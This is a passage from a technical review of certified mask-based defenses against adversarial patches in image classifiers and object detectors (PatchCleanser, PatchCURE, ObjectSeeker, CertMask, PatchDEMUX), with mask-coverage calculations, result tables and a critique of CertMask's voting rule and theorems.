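The block version performs almost exactly like PatchCleanser, as one would expect, since its masks again hide squares of 64 pixels.

The strips and the blocks lose accuracy for different reasons. With two-token strips, local attention throughout the network lowers certified accuracy only from 47.8% to 44.2%. Most of the gap to PatchCleanser comes from masks that hide 29% of the image at a time, although the patch covers only 2%. With blocks, the masks are as small as PatchCleanser's, but local attention lowers certified accuracy from 61.6% to 46.8%. The undefended block network is also less accurate than the ordinary transformer, at 72.7% against 83.7%.

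Feature maps with wide receptive fields are also more sensitive to large patches. Xiang and colleagues tested patches up to 192 pixels wide and found that certified accuracy fell fastest for the two-token strips. A patch that touches any part of a strip can affect every feature in it, so the defense must mask more strips across the entire image when the patch is wider.

### Feature masking for detection

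Detection needs only one mask at a time and loses less accuracy from feature masking than recovery does. Xiang and colleagues compared several detectors on ImageNet against the same 32-pixel patch, requiring all masked predictions to agree in their own feature-map version:

| Detector | What it masks | Certified accuracy | Images per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| PatchGuard++ | features of a convolutional network | 49.8% | 151 |
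| PATCHCURE, blocks of 2×2 tokens | features of a transformer | 59.5% | 167 |
| PATCHCURE, two-token strips | features of a transformer | 64.7% | 197 |
| Minority Reports, simplified | pixels | 74.3% | 2.5 |

PATCHCURE with two-token strips is nearly 80 times as fast as the pixel-masking detector, but its certified accuracy is about ten percentage points lower. For recovery, the drop is about 17 points, because two strips can hide more than half of the feature map.

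PatchGuard++ speeds up by a similar amount but loses almost 25 points. The original PatchGuard++ results that Huang and colleagues reproduce are even lower, between 28.0% and 39.0% depending on the confidence threshold.

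## Other patch shapes, several patches and unknown patch size

The mask sets described so far protect against one square patch with a side of at most p pixels. A real patch may be long and thin, round or tilted. An attacker may also use two patches, and the defender may not know their size. PatchCleanser's proof also holds for other sets of allowed patches, as long as the masks cover all of them. Covering them requires more masks or masks that hide more of the image, and usually both.

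### Every rectangle up to 1% of the image

Suppose the attacker may use any upright rectangle that covers at most 1% of a 224×224 image (501 whole pixels). That allows 2,588 combinations of height and width, from a single pixel to a strip two pixels high across the full width of the image. No single rectangular mask shape works for all of them, because a mask large enough to cover both a full-width strip and a full-height strip would cover the entire image.

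Xiang and colleagues use six rectangles that between them contain every allowed patch. Their proof goes through the possible heights. A patch between 6 and 12 pixels high, for example, can be at most 83 pixels wide, since 6 × 84 = 504 is already too many. It therefore fits inside a rectangle of 12×83 pixels. The other five cases work the same way. All sizes in the table give height first, and the last three columns assume PatchCleanser's default of six masks per axis:

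| Patch height | Largest width | Rectangle that contains it | Mask | Number of masks | Share of the image under one mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 224 | 5×224 | 41×224 | 6 | 18% |
| 6–12 | 83 | 12×83 | 47×106 | 36 | 10% |
| 13–23 | 38 | 23×38 | 56×69 | 36 | 8% |
| 24–39 | 20 | 39×20 | 69×54 | 36 | 7% |
| 40–84 | 12 | 84×12 | 107×47 | 36 | 10% |
| 85–224 | 5 | 224×5 | 224×41 | 6 | 18% |

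The mask sizes come from the budget formula, applied to each axis separately. For the 23×38 rectangle:

- Vertically, the patch bound is 23. The stride is ⌈(224 − 23 + 1)/6⌉ = 34 and the mask is 23 + 34 − 1 = 56 pixels high. The masks start at rows 0, 34, 68, 102, 136 and 168.
- Horizontally, the patch bound is 38. The stride is ⌈187/6⌉ = 32 and the mask is 38 + 32 − 1 = 69 pixels wide. The masks start at columns 0, 32, 64, 96, 128 and 155.

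Masks placed at the 36 combinations of these starting points cover every patch of up to 23×38 pixels. The full-width strip needs only six masks because it has one possible horizontal position.

The six rectangles together need 156 masks, which double masking uses as one set. The classifier has to be right under every pair of masks, including pairs of different shapes, which takes 156 × 157/2 = 12,246 checks instead of 666. Some of those pairs are also much harder because they hide more of the image. Two of the full-width masks can hide 37% of it, while two masks for a 1% square hide at most 12%.

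The drop in certified accuracy is accordingly large. On 500 random ImageNet photographs, PatchCleanser's certified accuracy fell from 68.2% against a 1% square to 49.8% against any 1% rectangle. It fell from 92.6% to 82.6% on CIFAR-10, and from 96.6% to 91.8% on ImageNette, a set of ten easily recognised ImageNet classes. Even so, 49.8% is well above the 32.3% that the best earlier recovery defense certified on ImageNet against the square alone.

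Clean accuracy on ImageNet was slightly higher with the rectangle masks, at 85.4% compared with 84.2%, a difference of six photographs. Xiang and colleagues suggest this is because a wrong label is less likely to survive a second round with more masks.

The certificates also cover some patches above the 1% limit, because they hold for every patch that fits inside one of the six rectangles. The largest rectangle, 5×224, has 1,120 pixels, or 2.2% of the image.

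Xiang and colleagues note that other sets of rectangles would work in place of these six. Two rectangles are enough, because patches up to 22 pixels high fit inside a 22×224 strip, and taller ones are at most 21 pixels wide and fit inside a 224×21 strip. This would need only 12 masks and 78 checks, but each mask would hide about a quarter of the image, and a pair could hide half of it.

### Irregular and tilted patches

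A patch of any other shape has a bounding box, the smallest upright rectangle that contains it. A mask that covers the box covers the patch. The converse holds for rectangular masks, because a rectangle that contains the patch's highest, lowest, leftmost and rightmost pixels contains the whole box. The defender can therefore replace the patch with its box and use the ordinary rule. A certificate for a 22×22 square, for instance, also holds for a disc 22 pixels across.

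Tilting a patch enlarges its box. A 22×22 sticker turned by 45 degrees is about 31.1 pixels from corner to corner, so its box spans 32 or 33 pixels on each axis. The sticker still covers just under 1% of the image, but no rectangle in the table contains a 32×32 box. If the box starts at pixel 30 on both axes, none of the 156 masks covers it. "Any 1% rectangle" in these results includes only upright rectangles. To allow for tilted square stickers of this size, the defender would have to plan for a 33-pixel square.

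When the shape is known in advance, the mask can follow its outline. In Minority Reports, McCoyd and colleagues build such a mask from nine copies of the shape, shifted by −1, 0 or 1 pixels in each direction, and hide every pixel that any copy covers. If the mask is centred on the patch, or off by at most one pixel in each direction, one copy lies exactly on the patch, so nine mask positions cover it, as the voting grid requires. For a w × h rectangle, the copies fill a (w + 2) × (h + 2) rectangle, which for a 5×5 patch is the familiar 7×7 mask.

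The method is useful for shapes that leave most of their bounding box empty. For example, a diagonal line of five pixels has a 5×5 bounding box. A rectangular mask would be 7×7 and hide 49 pixels, while the nine shifted copies of the line cover only 29.

The same idea gives masks for single coverage at any stride s. Each mask hides all s² copies of the shape shifted 0 to s − 1 pixels down and 0 to s − 1 pixels to the right. For a square patch, these copies fill a square of side p + s − 1, which matches the original rule. However, coverage is guaranteed only if the patch has the expected shape and orientation, since a mask made for one diagonal line doesn't cover a line that slopes the other way.

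### Several patches

Two small patches in opposite corners have a bounding box as large as the image, so a single block cannot cover both without hiding nearly everything. Xiang and colleagues instead apply several masks at once. For each of the K patches, the ordinary set contains a mask that covers it, so some combination of K masks covers them all. The defender doesn't know which combination that is, so the new mask set has to contain every combination of K masks.

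The rest of the double-masking proof is unchanged, with each combination of K masks treated as a single mask. Because double masking applies two of these combinations at a time, the classifier must label an image correctly under every combination of 2K masks to certify it.

With 36 masks and two patches, that means combinations of two and of four. If a mask may appear more than once in a combination, there are

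- 36 × 37/2 = 666 combinations of two masks, and
- 39 × 38 × 37 × 36/24 = 82,251 combinations of four.

The second number is somewhat too high as a count of predictions, because repeating a mask doesn't change the image. If four masks are applied and two of them are the same, the image depends only on which three masks were used, not on which one was repeated. Without such duplicates, 66,711 masked images remain. At 192 predictions a second, checking them takes almost six minutes per photograph, compared with three and a half seconds for one patch.

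These figures show how fast the work grows, but they may not describe the published test, since Xiang and colleagues don't state how many masks they used against two patches. With nine masks instead of 36, there would be 45 combinations of two and only 255 different images to check, but each mask would be 89 pixels wide instead of 55.

PatchCleanser certified 63.2% of the 500 ImageNet photographs against one 2% square, but only 45.8% against two 1% squares, which give the attacker about the same number of pixels. Splitting the patch this way also lowered the certified share from 91.2% to 76.6% on CIFAR-10 and from 95.6% to 89.2% on ImageNette. The split helps the attacker because the defense must hide more of the image. With 36 masks per patch, four masks for 1% squares can hide 24% of the image, while two masks for a 2% square hide at most 16%.

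Detection takes less computation than recovery here too. A detector that demands unanimous predictions needs only the combinations of K masks, so for two patches the classifier has to be right under every pair of masks. This is the same two-mask correctness that PatchCleanser requires to certify recovery from one patch, so an image that meets it would also qualify, with the same masks, for certified detection of two patches.

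### Patches larger than expected

All of these mask sets depend on a patch size that the defender has to choose beforehand. That size is hard to know in a photograph of a real scene, because halving the camera's distance doubles a sticker's width in pixels, and the attacker may print a larger sticker.

Overestimating p costs certified accuracy, but underestimating it removes the guarantee, because a patch even one pixel too large has positions that no mask covers. The number of such positions rises quickly with the size of the patch. For the standard 36 masks, which have a side of 64 pixels and protect against 32-pixel patches:

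| Actual patch side | Positions that no mask covers |
|---|---|
| 32 | none |
| 33 | 4% |
| 40 | 34% |
| 48 | 67% |
| 64 | 99.9% |
| 65 or more | all |

A single uncovered position voids the guarantee against the larger patch, but the certificates for patches of up to 32 pixels remain valid.

Xiang and colleagues list this dependence on the patch's size and shape among PatchCleanser's limitations. Using masks of several shapes reduces the dependence on shape, but there is still an upper limit on size.

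### ObjectSeeker: hiding everything on one side of a line

*ObjectSeeker* (Xiang, Valtchanov and colleagues, 2022) presents a mask set that needs no limit on patch size. It protects object detectors, which draw a labeled box around each object in a picture. The defense is against hiding attacks, in which a patch makes the detector miss an object such as a pedestrian.

ObjectSeeker divides the image with k evenly spaced vertical lines and k horizontal ones. For each line, it runs the detector twice, once with each side masked. This makes 4k masked images, or 120 with the default k = 30.

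In a picture 620 pixels wide, the vertical lines lie at pixels 20, 40, and so on up to 600. If a patch occupies columns 200–249, the lines at 220 and 240 cut through it. Each of the other 28 lines leaves the whole patch on one side, so hiding that side covers the patch. The horizontal lines provide more covering masks in the same way.

Some mask covers the patch unless every line cuts it. For that to happen in this example, the patch would have to span at least 582 of the 620 columns and nearly all the rows, which is about 88% of the area of a square picture. The spacing of the lines still matters because a mask that ends at the nearest line may hide up to 19 columns beyond the patch's edge. Adding lines reduces how much of the picture is hidden unnecessarily, but Xiang and colleagues found little improvement beyond 30.

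These masks would be useless for PatchCleanser, which needs the correct label under every mask, because some of them hide almost the whole image. An object detector can report boxes from different masked images together, so a box found in one image doesn't have to agree with the results from the others. If the detector finds the pedestrian in a masked image that hides the whole patch, the defense can then miss the pedestrian only by discarding that box later.

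ObjectSeeker has to discard some boxes because the detector may find the same object in dozens of masked images. It also runs the detector on the unmasked image, and removes a masked-image box if more than 60% of its area lies inside an unmasked-image box with the same label. It groups the remaining boxes by overlap and merges each group into one large box.

An attacker might try to exploit this step by creating a false box that displaces the good one. The 60% rule limits the damage. Suppose the object measures 100×100 pixels and the good box covers 6,500 pixels, 500 of them outside the object. A box that displaces it must contain more than 3,900 of those pixels. At most 500 of them can be off the object, so the new box still covers more than 3,400 of the object's 10,000 pixels, or 34%. In general, this guaranteed share is

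(0.6 × area of the good box − its area outside the object) / area of the object.

Merging can only enlarge a box, so it never reduces the overlap.

The certificate for an object therefore depends on how well the detector works on partly hidden images. For every allowed patch position, it requires at least one mask that covers the patch and still lets the detector find a correctly labeled box whose guaranteed share is above a chosen threshold. The threshold is zero in the main experiments, so any overlap with the object is enough. The certificate doesn't prevent the attacker from adding false boxes, and it allows a box much larger than the object.

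Checking every allowed position requires a list of allowed patches. ObjectSeeker runs without knowing the patch's size, but certifying it requires specifying one. Xiang and colleagues call certification against an unknown patch impossible. ObjectSeeker uses the same 120 masks for every patch, so a wrong guess about the size doesn't leave the deployed defense with badly sized masks. The defender can also compute certificates for as many sizes as needed.

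Xiang and colleagues tested two detectors, YOLOR and Swin, on two photo datasets, VOC with 20 kinds of object and COCO with 80. They report certified recall, the share of labelled objects that have a certificate. The results are for a square patch covering 1% of the image, with the detectors adjusted to find 80% of the objects in clean VOC images and 60% in clean COCO images. A patch counts as far away if the gap between it and the object is more than 10% of the image's height and width.

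| Detector and dataset | Patch far from the object | Patch close to the object | Patch over the object |
|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOR, VOC | 58.9% | 46.7% | 18.0% |
| Swin, VOC | 68.0% | 55.2% | 22.5% |
| YOLOR, COCO | 41.5% | 28.8% | 15.5% |
| Swin, COCO | 34.9% | 24.8% | 11.7% |

The last column applies if the attacker may put the patch anywhere, because patches over the object are the hardest case. Masking everything on the patch's side of a line usually hides part of the object too, and may hide all of a small object. DetectorGuard, an earlier certified defense from the same group, did worse in every column. With YOLOR on VOC it certified 32.7%, 25.1% and 12.0%, and it didn't guarantee the label.

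The masks remained effective across patch sizes and shapes. As the patch grew from 1% to 10% of the image, certified recall barely changed for patches beside the object, though it fell for patches over it. With YOLOR on VOC, certified recall for patches over the object ranged from 16.8% to 21.3% when the patch was a rectangle covering 1% of the image, with proportions from 16:1 to 1:16. For patches elsewhere, it was almost identical across these shapes. Average precision, a standard score that combines missed objects and false boxes, fell by only about one point on clean images. The main drawback is that the detector must run 121 times per image. Xiang and colleagues reduced the processing time to 40 milliseconds for a VOC image by using eight graphics processors and some further optimisation.

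Against two patches, ObjectSeeker again needs pairs of masks, but not combinations of four, because it has no second round. In a small test with 40 basic masks, 200 VOC images and two patches of 0.5% each, it certified 51.7% of objects when the patches were far from the object, 24.6% when they were close to it and 5.1% when they were over it. Because an image has more than 100 billion pairs of patch positions, Xiang and colleagues checked only one pair in 2,500. An object that passed might still fail at an unchecked pair, so the true figures could be lower.

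## CertMask: counting the fewest masks for repeated coverage

PatchCleanser needs a second round of masks to find out which first-round predictions the attacker could not influence. CertMask, which Lyu and colleagues published in the proceedings of the AI conference AAAI in March 2026, uses only one round. It covers every patch six times instead of once and chooses the label by a vote among the masked predictions. Lyu and colleagues claim that CertMask certifies recovery for many more images than PatchCleanser, and that its computation grows only in proportion to the number of masks.

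If that were right, recovery would take hardly more computation than detection. The covering argument holds, although it uses more masks than necessary. The flaw is in the vote, which an attacker can win even on images the classifier labels correctly under every mask.

### From covering patches to covering points

Lyu and colleagues define a mask's effective coverage area as the region where a patch's centre can lie if the mask fully covers the patch. They find this area by shrinking the mask by half a patch width on every side. For a 48×48 mask and a 32×32 patch, the area is 16×16 pixels. If the areas of all the masks together fill the image, at least one mask fully covers the patch wherever the patch's centre lies.

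For single coverage, CertMask overlaps neighbouring masks by one patch width, so that at least one mask fully covers the patch wherever it is. With image side n, mask side m and patch side p, the masks are spaced m − p apart, so each axis needs ⌈n/(m − p)⌉ masks.

CertMask gives two layouts for repeated coverage. Replicated tiling uses the same grid of masks several times, while offset tiling moves the masks in smaller steps. The main experiments use steps of (m − p)/3 pixels across and (m − p)/2 pixels down, so any given patch lies within three mask columns and two mask rows, and six masks cover it. A mask that runs off one side of the image continues on the opposite side. This maintains coverage at the borders, where Minority Reports lost it.

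The classifier then labels the image under every mask, and CertMask combines the labels as follows:

1. If they all agree, return the common label.
2. If they disagree and one label appears exactly as many times as the coverage count, here six, return that label.
3. Otherwise, return the most frequent label.

The second step identifies the true label by its vote count. The attacker controls every prediction except the six whose masks cover the patch, so if all the others are wrong, the true label has exactly six votes.

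### The reported gain

For a patch covering 2% of an ImageNet photograph, Lyu and colleagues report large gains with all three networks they tested, including ResMLP, which uses neither convolution nor attention.

| Network | CertMask, clean | CertMask, certified | PatchCleanser, clean | PatchCleanser, certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet | 81.7% | 69.8% | 81.6% | 53.0% |
| Vision transformer | 84.5% | 75.5% | 83.9% | 62.1% |
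| ResMLP | 80.0% | 69.8% | 79.4% | 53.8% |

With a 2.4% patch on CIFAR-10, the transformer's certified accuracy is 96.4%, compared with 89.1% for PatchCleanser. With a 2% patch on ImageNette, it is 99.0%, compared with 96.4% for PatchCleanser.

Lyu and colleagues credit the gain partly to their fixed masks. PatchCleanser's double masking uses no randomness either, although they describe its two rounds as randomised.

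Two of the other results are hard to reconcile. In a test of mask size, certified accuracy on ImageNet falls from about 76% with 40-pixel masks to about 62% with 120-pixel masks. In a test of patch size, it is still around 66.8% for a patch 130 pixels wide. Covering that patch requires a mask at least 130 pixels wide, which hides more of the image than a 120-pixel mask, so certified accuracy should be below 62%.

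### Seven masks where six are enough

The CertMask paper's title calls its mask coverage "theoretically optimal", and two theorems in the paper give the smallest number of masks that can cover every patch. For a 32-pixel patch and 64-pixel masks on a 224-pixel image, that minimum is ⌈224/32⌉ = 7 masks per axis, but PatchCleanser covers the same patches with six masks of the same size per axis.

The difference comes from the border. Lyu and colleagues require the effective coverage areas to fill the whole image, as if a patch's centre could lie on the image's edge. But their threat model puts the patch inside the image, so the centre of a 32-pixel patch is always at least 16 pixels from the edge. That leaves a range of 192 pixels per axis for the centre, and 192/32 = 6.

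The seventh mask is also unnecessary for a patch that hangs over the edge of the picture, because the visible part is a smaller patch that the six masks already cover. In two dimensions, the theorem gives a minimum of 49 masks, while PatchCleanser's grid has 36.

The lower bound for repeated coverage also contains a rounding error. Lyu and colleagues round the number of masks for single coverage up to a whole number and then multiply it by the coverage count, when they should multiply first. For an image as high as one effective coverage area and one and a half times as wide, their lower bound for covering every patch twice is four masks, but by their own formula offset tiling needs only three.

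With 48-pixel masks and a 32-pixel patch, the claimed minimum for sixfold coverage is 1,176 masks. The true minimum is 864. The exact rule gives 144 masks for single coverage, and using each of them six times gives sixfold coverage with 864. Fewer would not be enough, because the image has room for 144 patches placed so that no mask covers two of them, and each patch must be covered by six masks.

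The published layout uses more masks than necessary, but the surplus masks do not reduce its coverage.

### How many predictions one round takes

Lyu and colleagues say that using a single round of masking greatly reduces computation. By their account, computation grows with the square of the number of masks in PatchCleanser, but only linearly in CertMask. This is correct for the worst case of double masking, but the two defenses use different numbers of masks.

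Their formula for offset tiling with three masks across and two down is

⌈3n/(m − p)⌉ × ⌈2n/(m − p)⌉.

With 48-pixel masks and a 32-pixel patch, the count is 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks. CertMask requires a prediction under each mask for every image, patched or not, which takes about six seconds per image at 192 predictions a second. PatchCleanser uses 36 masks and requires at most 666 predictions per image, or 71 with challenger masking.

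The same formula gives the following numbers for the other mask sizes in the paper. All images are 224 pixels wide when the defense masks them.

| Dataset and patch | Patch side | Mask side | Masks for sixfold coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, 1% | 22 | 32 | 3,060 |
| ImageNet, 2% | 32 | 48 | 1,176 |
| ImageNet, 3% | 39 | 56 | 1,080 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.4% | 14 | 16 | 75,264 |
| CIFAR-10, 2.4% | 35 | 56 | 704 |

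The fourth row is very unlikely to describe what Lyu and colleagues ran. With a 14-pixel patch, a 16-pixel mask has an effective coverage area two pixels wide, so offset tiling would have to move the mask by two thirds of a pixel at a time. Many of the 75,264 masks would coincide. Running them all on CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images would take about 45 days at the same speed.

The experiments may have used fewer masks or a different layout. The paper reports neither the number of masks used nor any running time, so its claim of greater efficiency is based only on how the amount of computation grows with the number of masks.

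### Six copies of one mask

Replicated tiling repeats the same masks. Repeating them adds no information, because a classifier that receives the same masked image six times returns the same label each time. Lyu and colleagues suggest spreading the repetitions over several processing rounds or video frames, but successive frames are different images, and the certificate applies to a single image.

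Their results show this clearly. They tested the transformer on ImageNet with a 3% patch and 56-pixel masks:

| Coverage count and layout | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 82.0% | 78.6% |
| 2, offset | 80.8% | 77.0% |
| 3, offset | 82.5% | 76.2% |
| 4, offset | 83.4% | 74.9% |
| 5, offset | 83.8% | 75.7% |
| 6, offset | 84.5% | 74.0% |
| 6, replicated | 82.0% | 78.6% |

The first and last rows are identical because replicated tiling multiplies every label's votes by six. A label has exactly six votes with replicated tiling if and only if it has exactly one vote under single coverage, so the voting rule returns the same label in both cases.

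Lyu and colleagues attribute the higher certified accuracy of replicated tiling to its fixed layout, which they say hides fewer important regions. A simpler explanation is that it has fewer distinct masks. By their formula, single coverage takes 196 masks here and sixfold offset tiling takes 1,080. If an image counts as certified when the classifier is right under every mask, each additional distinct mask gives the classifier another chance to be wrong.

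The CertMask paper also says that a higher coverage count raises clean accuracy because it reduces the number of masks per image and makes the masking less aggressive. But under the paper's formula, a higher coverage count increases the number of masks, and each mask still hides the same 56×56 pixels.

The voting rule better explains the clean accuracy. Under single coverage, a label with exactly one vote wins. If the classifier predicts "dog" under 195 masks of a clean photograph and "wolf" under one, CertMask returns "wolf". With sixfold offset tiling, a wrong label wins this way only when exactly six masks produce it, which is probably much rarer.

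Lyu and colleagues argue for repeated coverage by citing McCoyd and colleagues and Xiang and colleagues as evidence that it makes a defense more robust. However, PatchCleanser covers each patch only once, and Minority Reports uses its nine masks to tolerate isolated mistakes on clean images. In the table, certified accuracy is highest when only one mask covers each patch.

### How a wrong label wins the vote

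Coverage guarantees that some votes are correct, but it does not guarantee that the voting rule picks them.

The 6×6 toy image shows this on a small scale. It has nine 3×3 masks, and only one of them covers a 2×2 patch on rows 1–2 and columns 2–3. The coverage count is 1, so a label with exactly one vote wins. Suppose that the image shows a dog and the classifier labels it correctly under all nine masks. The attacker adds the patch and may now choose the other eight labels:

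| Votes on the attacked image | Label that CertMask returns |
|---|---|
| 1 "dog", 8 "cat" | "dog" |
| 2 "dog", 7 "cat" | "cat" |
| 2 "dog", 1 "fox", 6 "cat" | "fox" |

In the first row, the attacker changes every vote they can, and the rule works as intended. In the second row, the attacker leaves one more vote correct. No label now has exactly one vote, so the rule returns the most frequent label, which is wrong. In the third row, the attacker gives "fox" exactly one vote, and the rule returns "fox" as the certified prediction.

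The same attack works at full size. Of the 1,176 masks for a 32-pixel patch, six cover a typical patch, and the attacker controls the other 1,170 predictions. If the attacker leaves one of those predictions unchanged, "dog" gets seven votes and "cat" gets 1,169.

A real attacker would not need to aim for this, because masks that hide most of the patch will probably restore some correct votes on their own. At most 150 of the 1,176 masks touch any given 32-pixel patch, and the remaining 1,026 or more leave it fully visible. If the patch fools the classifier in all of those views, most votes are wrong, even if every mask that touches the patch restores the right label.

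The rule therefore works when a patch fools either few of the masked views or every view it can, but it fails for much of the range in between. Lyu and colleagues report no experiments attacking CertMask, so it is not known how often an ordinary patch would succeed.

The rule requiring exactly six votes can fail even against the attack it was designed for. A 48-pixel mask covers a 32-pixel patch in 17 starting positions per axis, not 16. If the masks start at the nearest whole pixels, about 30% of patch positions have eight, nine or twelve covering masks instead of six. When the attacker flips all the other votes at such a position, the true label has more than the six votes required in the second step, so the wrong majority wins. Masks one pixel smaller would give exactly six covering masks everywhere, but would not stop the other attacks.

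### One picture, two possible originals

A different voting rule would not repair the certificate, because one-mask correctness is not enough to identify the right label. The argument below is not from Xiang and colleagues.

Suppose a defense receives a picture with a cat's head at the left edge, a dog's head at the right edge and a stretch of fur in between. The picture could have come about in two ways:

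- The original was a dog with its tail on the left and its head on the right, and the attacker pasted a cat's head over the tail.
- The original was a cat with its head on the left and its tail on the right, and the attacker pasted a dog's head over the tail.

Suppose the fur in the middle is identical in both originals, pixel for pixel, and the two ends are too far apart for one mask to reach both. Both originals can then have one-mask correctness, because if a mask hides one end, the head or tail at the other end still identifies the animal.

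If one-mask correctness were enough for recovery, the defense would have to return "dog" in the first case and "cat" in the second. But it receives the same pixels both times, so no voting rule or other procedure that works from the picture can return the correct label in both cases, however many masks cover each patch.

Two-mask correctness excludes this situation. With one mask over each end, only the fur remains, so the classifier gives both originals the same label. That label is wrong for at least one of them, which therefore has no certificate. This is why PatchCleanser's condition for certification concerns pairs of masks.

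Detection avoids the problem because an alert is an acceptable answer in both cases. Masking the cat's head gives "dog" and masking the dog's head gives "cat", and this disagreement triggers the alert.

A single-round majority vote works for defenses that show the network only a small part of the image at a time, because a patch can then affect only a minority of the votes. In CertMask, however, each mask hides 5% of the image, and the attacker controls more than 99% of the votes at a typical patch position.

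### What the theorems prove

The abstract announces a proof that the coverage condition is sufficient for certification, and the introduction mentions both necessary and sufficient conditions for certified robustness. The paper contains four theorems:

1. A mask fully covers a patch exactly when the patch's centre lies in the mask's effective coverage interval.
2. Single coverage along one axis needs at least ⌈n/(m − p)⌉ masks.
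3. Repeated coverage in two dimensions needs at least the corresponding number of masks.
4. Replicated tiling uses at most twice that minimum.

All four are about geometry, and none mentions the classifier, the true label or the voting rule. The proofs, in Lyu and colleagues' appendix, add no condition on any of these. The paper also does not require the classifier to be correct under pairs of masks, a requirement that would have closed the gap. Checking every pair of the 1,176 masks would take 692,076 predictions per image, which would eliminate CertMask's advantage over PatchCleanser.

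CertMask defines certified accuracy as the share of images for which its certification procedure verifies that no allowed patch changes the prediction, but it does not write out the procedure. Neither the paper nor its page in the proceedings links to code. The PatchCleanser code includes the certification procedure, and Xiang and colleagues state that the code reproduces the results in the main part of their paper.

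### A figure for detection

The 75.5% most likely measures one-mask correctness. The simplified Minority Reports detector, which requires exactly that, reached 74.3% with somewhat larger masks, and the ViP detector by Li and colleagues reached 74.6%. CertMask's 13.4-point gain over PatchCleanser is also close to the 12-point gap between detection and recovery when both use the same 36 masks.

On that reading, 75.5% would be a valid certified detection result, provided that CertMask raised an alert whenever two masked predictions disagreed. Its clean accuracy would then also be 75.5%, rather than 84.5%, with false alarms counted as errors.

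Such a detector would also gain nothing from covering each patch six times. In the test with the 3% patch, single coverage certified 78.6% of the images, while sixfold offset tiling certified 74.0%. By the exact rule, single coverage with those 56-pixel masks takes 121 predictions instead of 1,080.

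## PatchDEMUX and MRCert: what else a covering mask set can certify

CertMask keeps the covering mask set but draws a conclusion from it that does not follow. Two other recent defenses also keep the mask set and change the conclusion, and their main proofs hold. PatchDEMUX certifies images that show several objects, and MRCert certifies images that may already contain a patch when the defender receives them.

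### A yes-or-no question for every class

A multi-label classifier decides for each class whether the image contains it, so it might find a dog, a bicycle and a person in one photograph. On COCO, which has 80 classes, *PatchDEMUX* treats this as 80 separate yes-or-no questions and runs double masking, PatchCleanser's two-round procedure, on each of them.

PatchCleanser's proof then applies to one class at a time. If the classifier correctly predicts whether the image contains a dog under every pair of masks, no allowed patch can change the defense's prediction for that class. Each run of the network covers all 80 classes, so certification with 36 masks still takes only 666 runs per image.

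The defense takes longer to run than it would for a single class, because the second round starts whenever the masked predictions disagree about any class. On 2,000 COCO photographs, the median time was 5.7 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for defending one class and 31 milliseconds for the undefended network.

The plain certificate assumes the worst about every class that fails the check. It counts a failed class as missed if the image contains it, and as a false detection if the image does not. This gives two lower bounds:

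certified recall = certified classes in the image / all classes in the image

certified precision = certified classes in the image / (certified classes in the image + uncertified classes not in the image)

For a whole dataset, PatchDEMUX adds up the counts over all images before dividing. The bounds hold against any allowed patch, but they are calculated as if the attacker could damage every uncertified class at once, even if the classes are vulnerable in different parts of the image.

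### One patch in one place

The location-aware certificate relies on a patch being in only one place. For each uncertified class, the defender records every mask that belongs to a pair giving the wrong answer. If a mask belongs to no such pair, a patch under that mask cannot change the answer for that class, because PatchCleanser's proof uses only pairs that include the mask covering the patch.

For each mask, the defender then counts the classes at risk from a patch under it. A single patch can damage at most as many classes as the largest count.

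Suppose we apply pairs of masks from a 2×2 grid to a photograph of a dog, a bicycle and a person. The classifier misses the dog when both bottom masks are on, the bicycle when both left masks are, and the person when both top masks are. It answers correctly under every other pair.

| Class | Patch under top left mask | Patch under top right mask | Patch under bottom left mask | Patch under bottom right mask |
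|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog | safe | safe | at risk | at risk |
| Bicycle | at risk | safe | at risk | safe |
| Person | at risk | at risk | safe | safe |
| Classes at risk | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

Each class fails under one pair, so the plain certificate gives a recall of 0 out of 3. But no column has more than two classes at risk, so the defense finds at least one of the three objects wherever the patch lies, and the location-aware recall is 1/3. This certificate gives only the number of classes, because which object the defense finds depends on the patch's location.

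Counting by mask gives the same result here as counting by patch position. Every mask in PatchCleanser's grid has a position that only it covers, so an attacker can always reach the worst column. On a 448-pixel image with a 64-pixel patch, counting by mask takes 36 counts instead of a check of 148,225 positions.

### When location helps

This method can help with an image only if at least two of its classes lack certificates and are vulnerable at different patch locations. If only one class lacks a certificate, the method doesn't help, because there is always some patch location that threatens that class.

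The method also fails for an object that a single mask hides. Suppose the top left mask hides the whole bicycle. Adding any other mask leaves it hidden, so every pair with the top left mask gives the wrong answer. Each of the four masks then belongs to a failing pair, so the bicycle is at risk wherever the patch lies.

Small objects often have this problem, because masks that cover every 64-pixel patch also cover every object of that size. Unless the surroundings reveal such an object, it cannot have a plain certificate, and taking location into account cannot change that. This may be one reason the published gains are small.

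Jacob, Xiang and Mittal, in *WIP*, a workshop paper from 2024, tested an early version on the COCO validation images from 2014. They used a ResNet-based classifier with 448-pixel images, a 64-pixel patch (2% of the image) and 36 masks. A class counted as present if its score exceeded 0.8:

| Setting | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| No defense, clean images | 88.1% | 79.2% |
| Defense, clean images | 92.7% | 61.8% |
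| Plain certificate | 47.4% | 38.6% |
| Location-aware certificate | 49.9% | 40.0% |

Jacob and colleagues describe the improvement as about four points in both precision and recall. Both gains are that large only against an attacker whose sole aim is to create false detections. The figures in the last row of the table hold against any attacker. They combine the worst patch location for missed objects with the worst one for false detections, but a single patch cannot be in both places, so the true worst case may be slightly better.

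The results also vary widely between classes. On a scale from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall over many score thresholds, the plain certificate reached 0.86 for "person", close to the undefended network's 0.96. For "toaster" it reached 0.01, but the undefended network scored only 0.33.

The full version, which *PatchDEMUX* presented at the computer vision conference CVPR in 2025, uses a vision transformer trained on partly hidden images. The patch again covers about 2% of the image, and there are 36 masks. On about 41,000 COCO photographs, raising the score threshold increases precision and lowers recall:

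| Certified recall | Certified precision, plain | Certified precision, location-aware |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 95.4% | 95.7% |
| 50% | 51.0% | 56.0% |
| 75% | 22.7% | 26.4% |

Location therefore adds most in the middle of the range. Certified average precision, which summarises these results over recall levels of 25% and above, rises from 41.8% to 44.9% with location. On clean images, average precision is 85.3% with the defense and 91.1% without it. On VOC, which has only 20 classes, location raises certified average precision from 54.9% to 56.0%.

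The gain from location comes entirely from the reasoning about predictions. Both certificates use the same masks and the same 666 predictions, and the deployed defense does not change, so the location-aware certificate only measures the existing protection more accurately.

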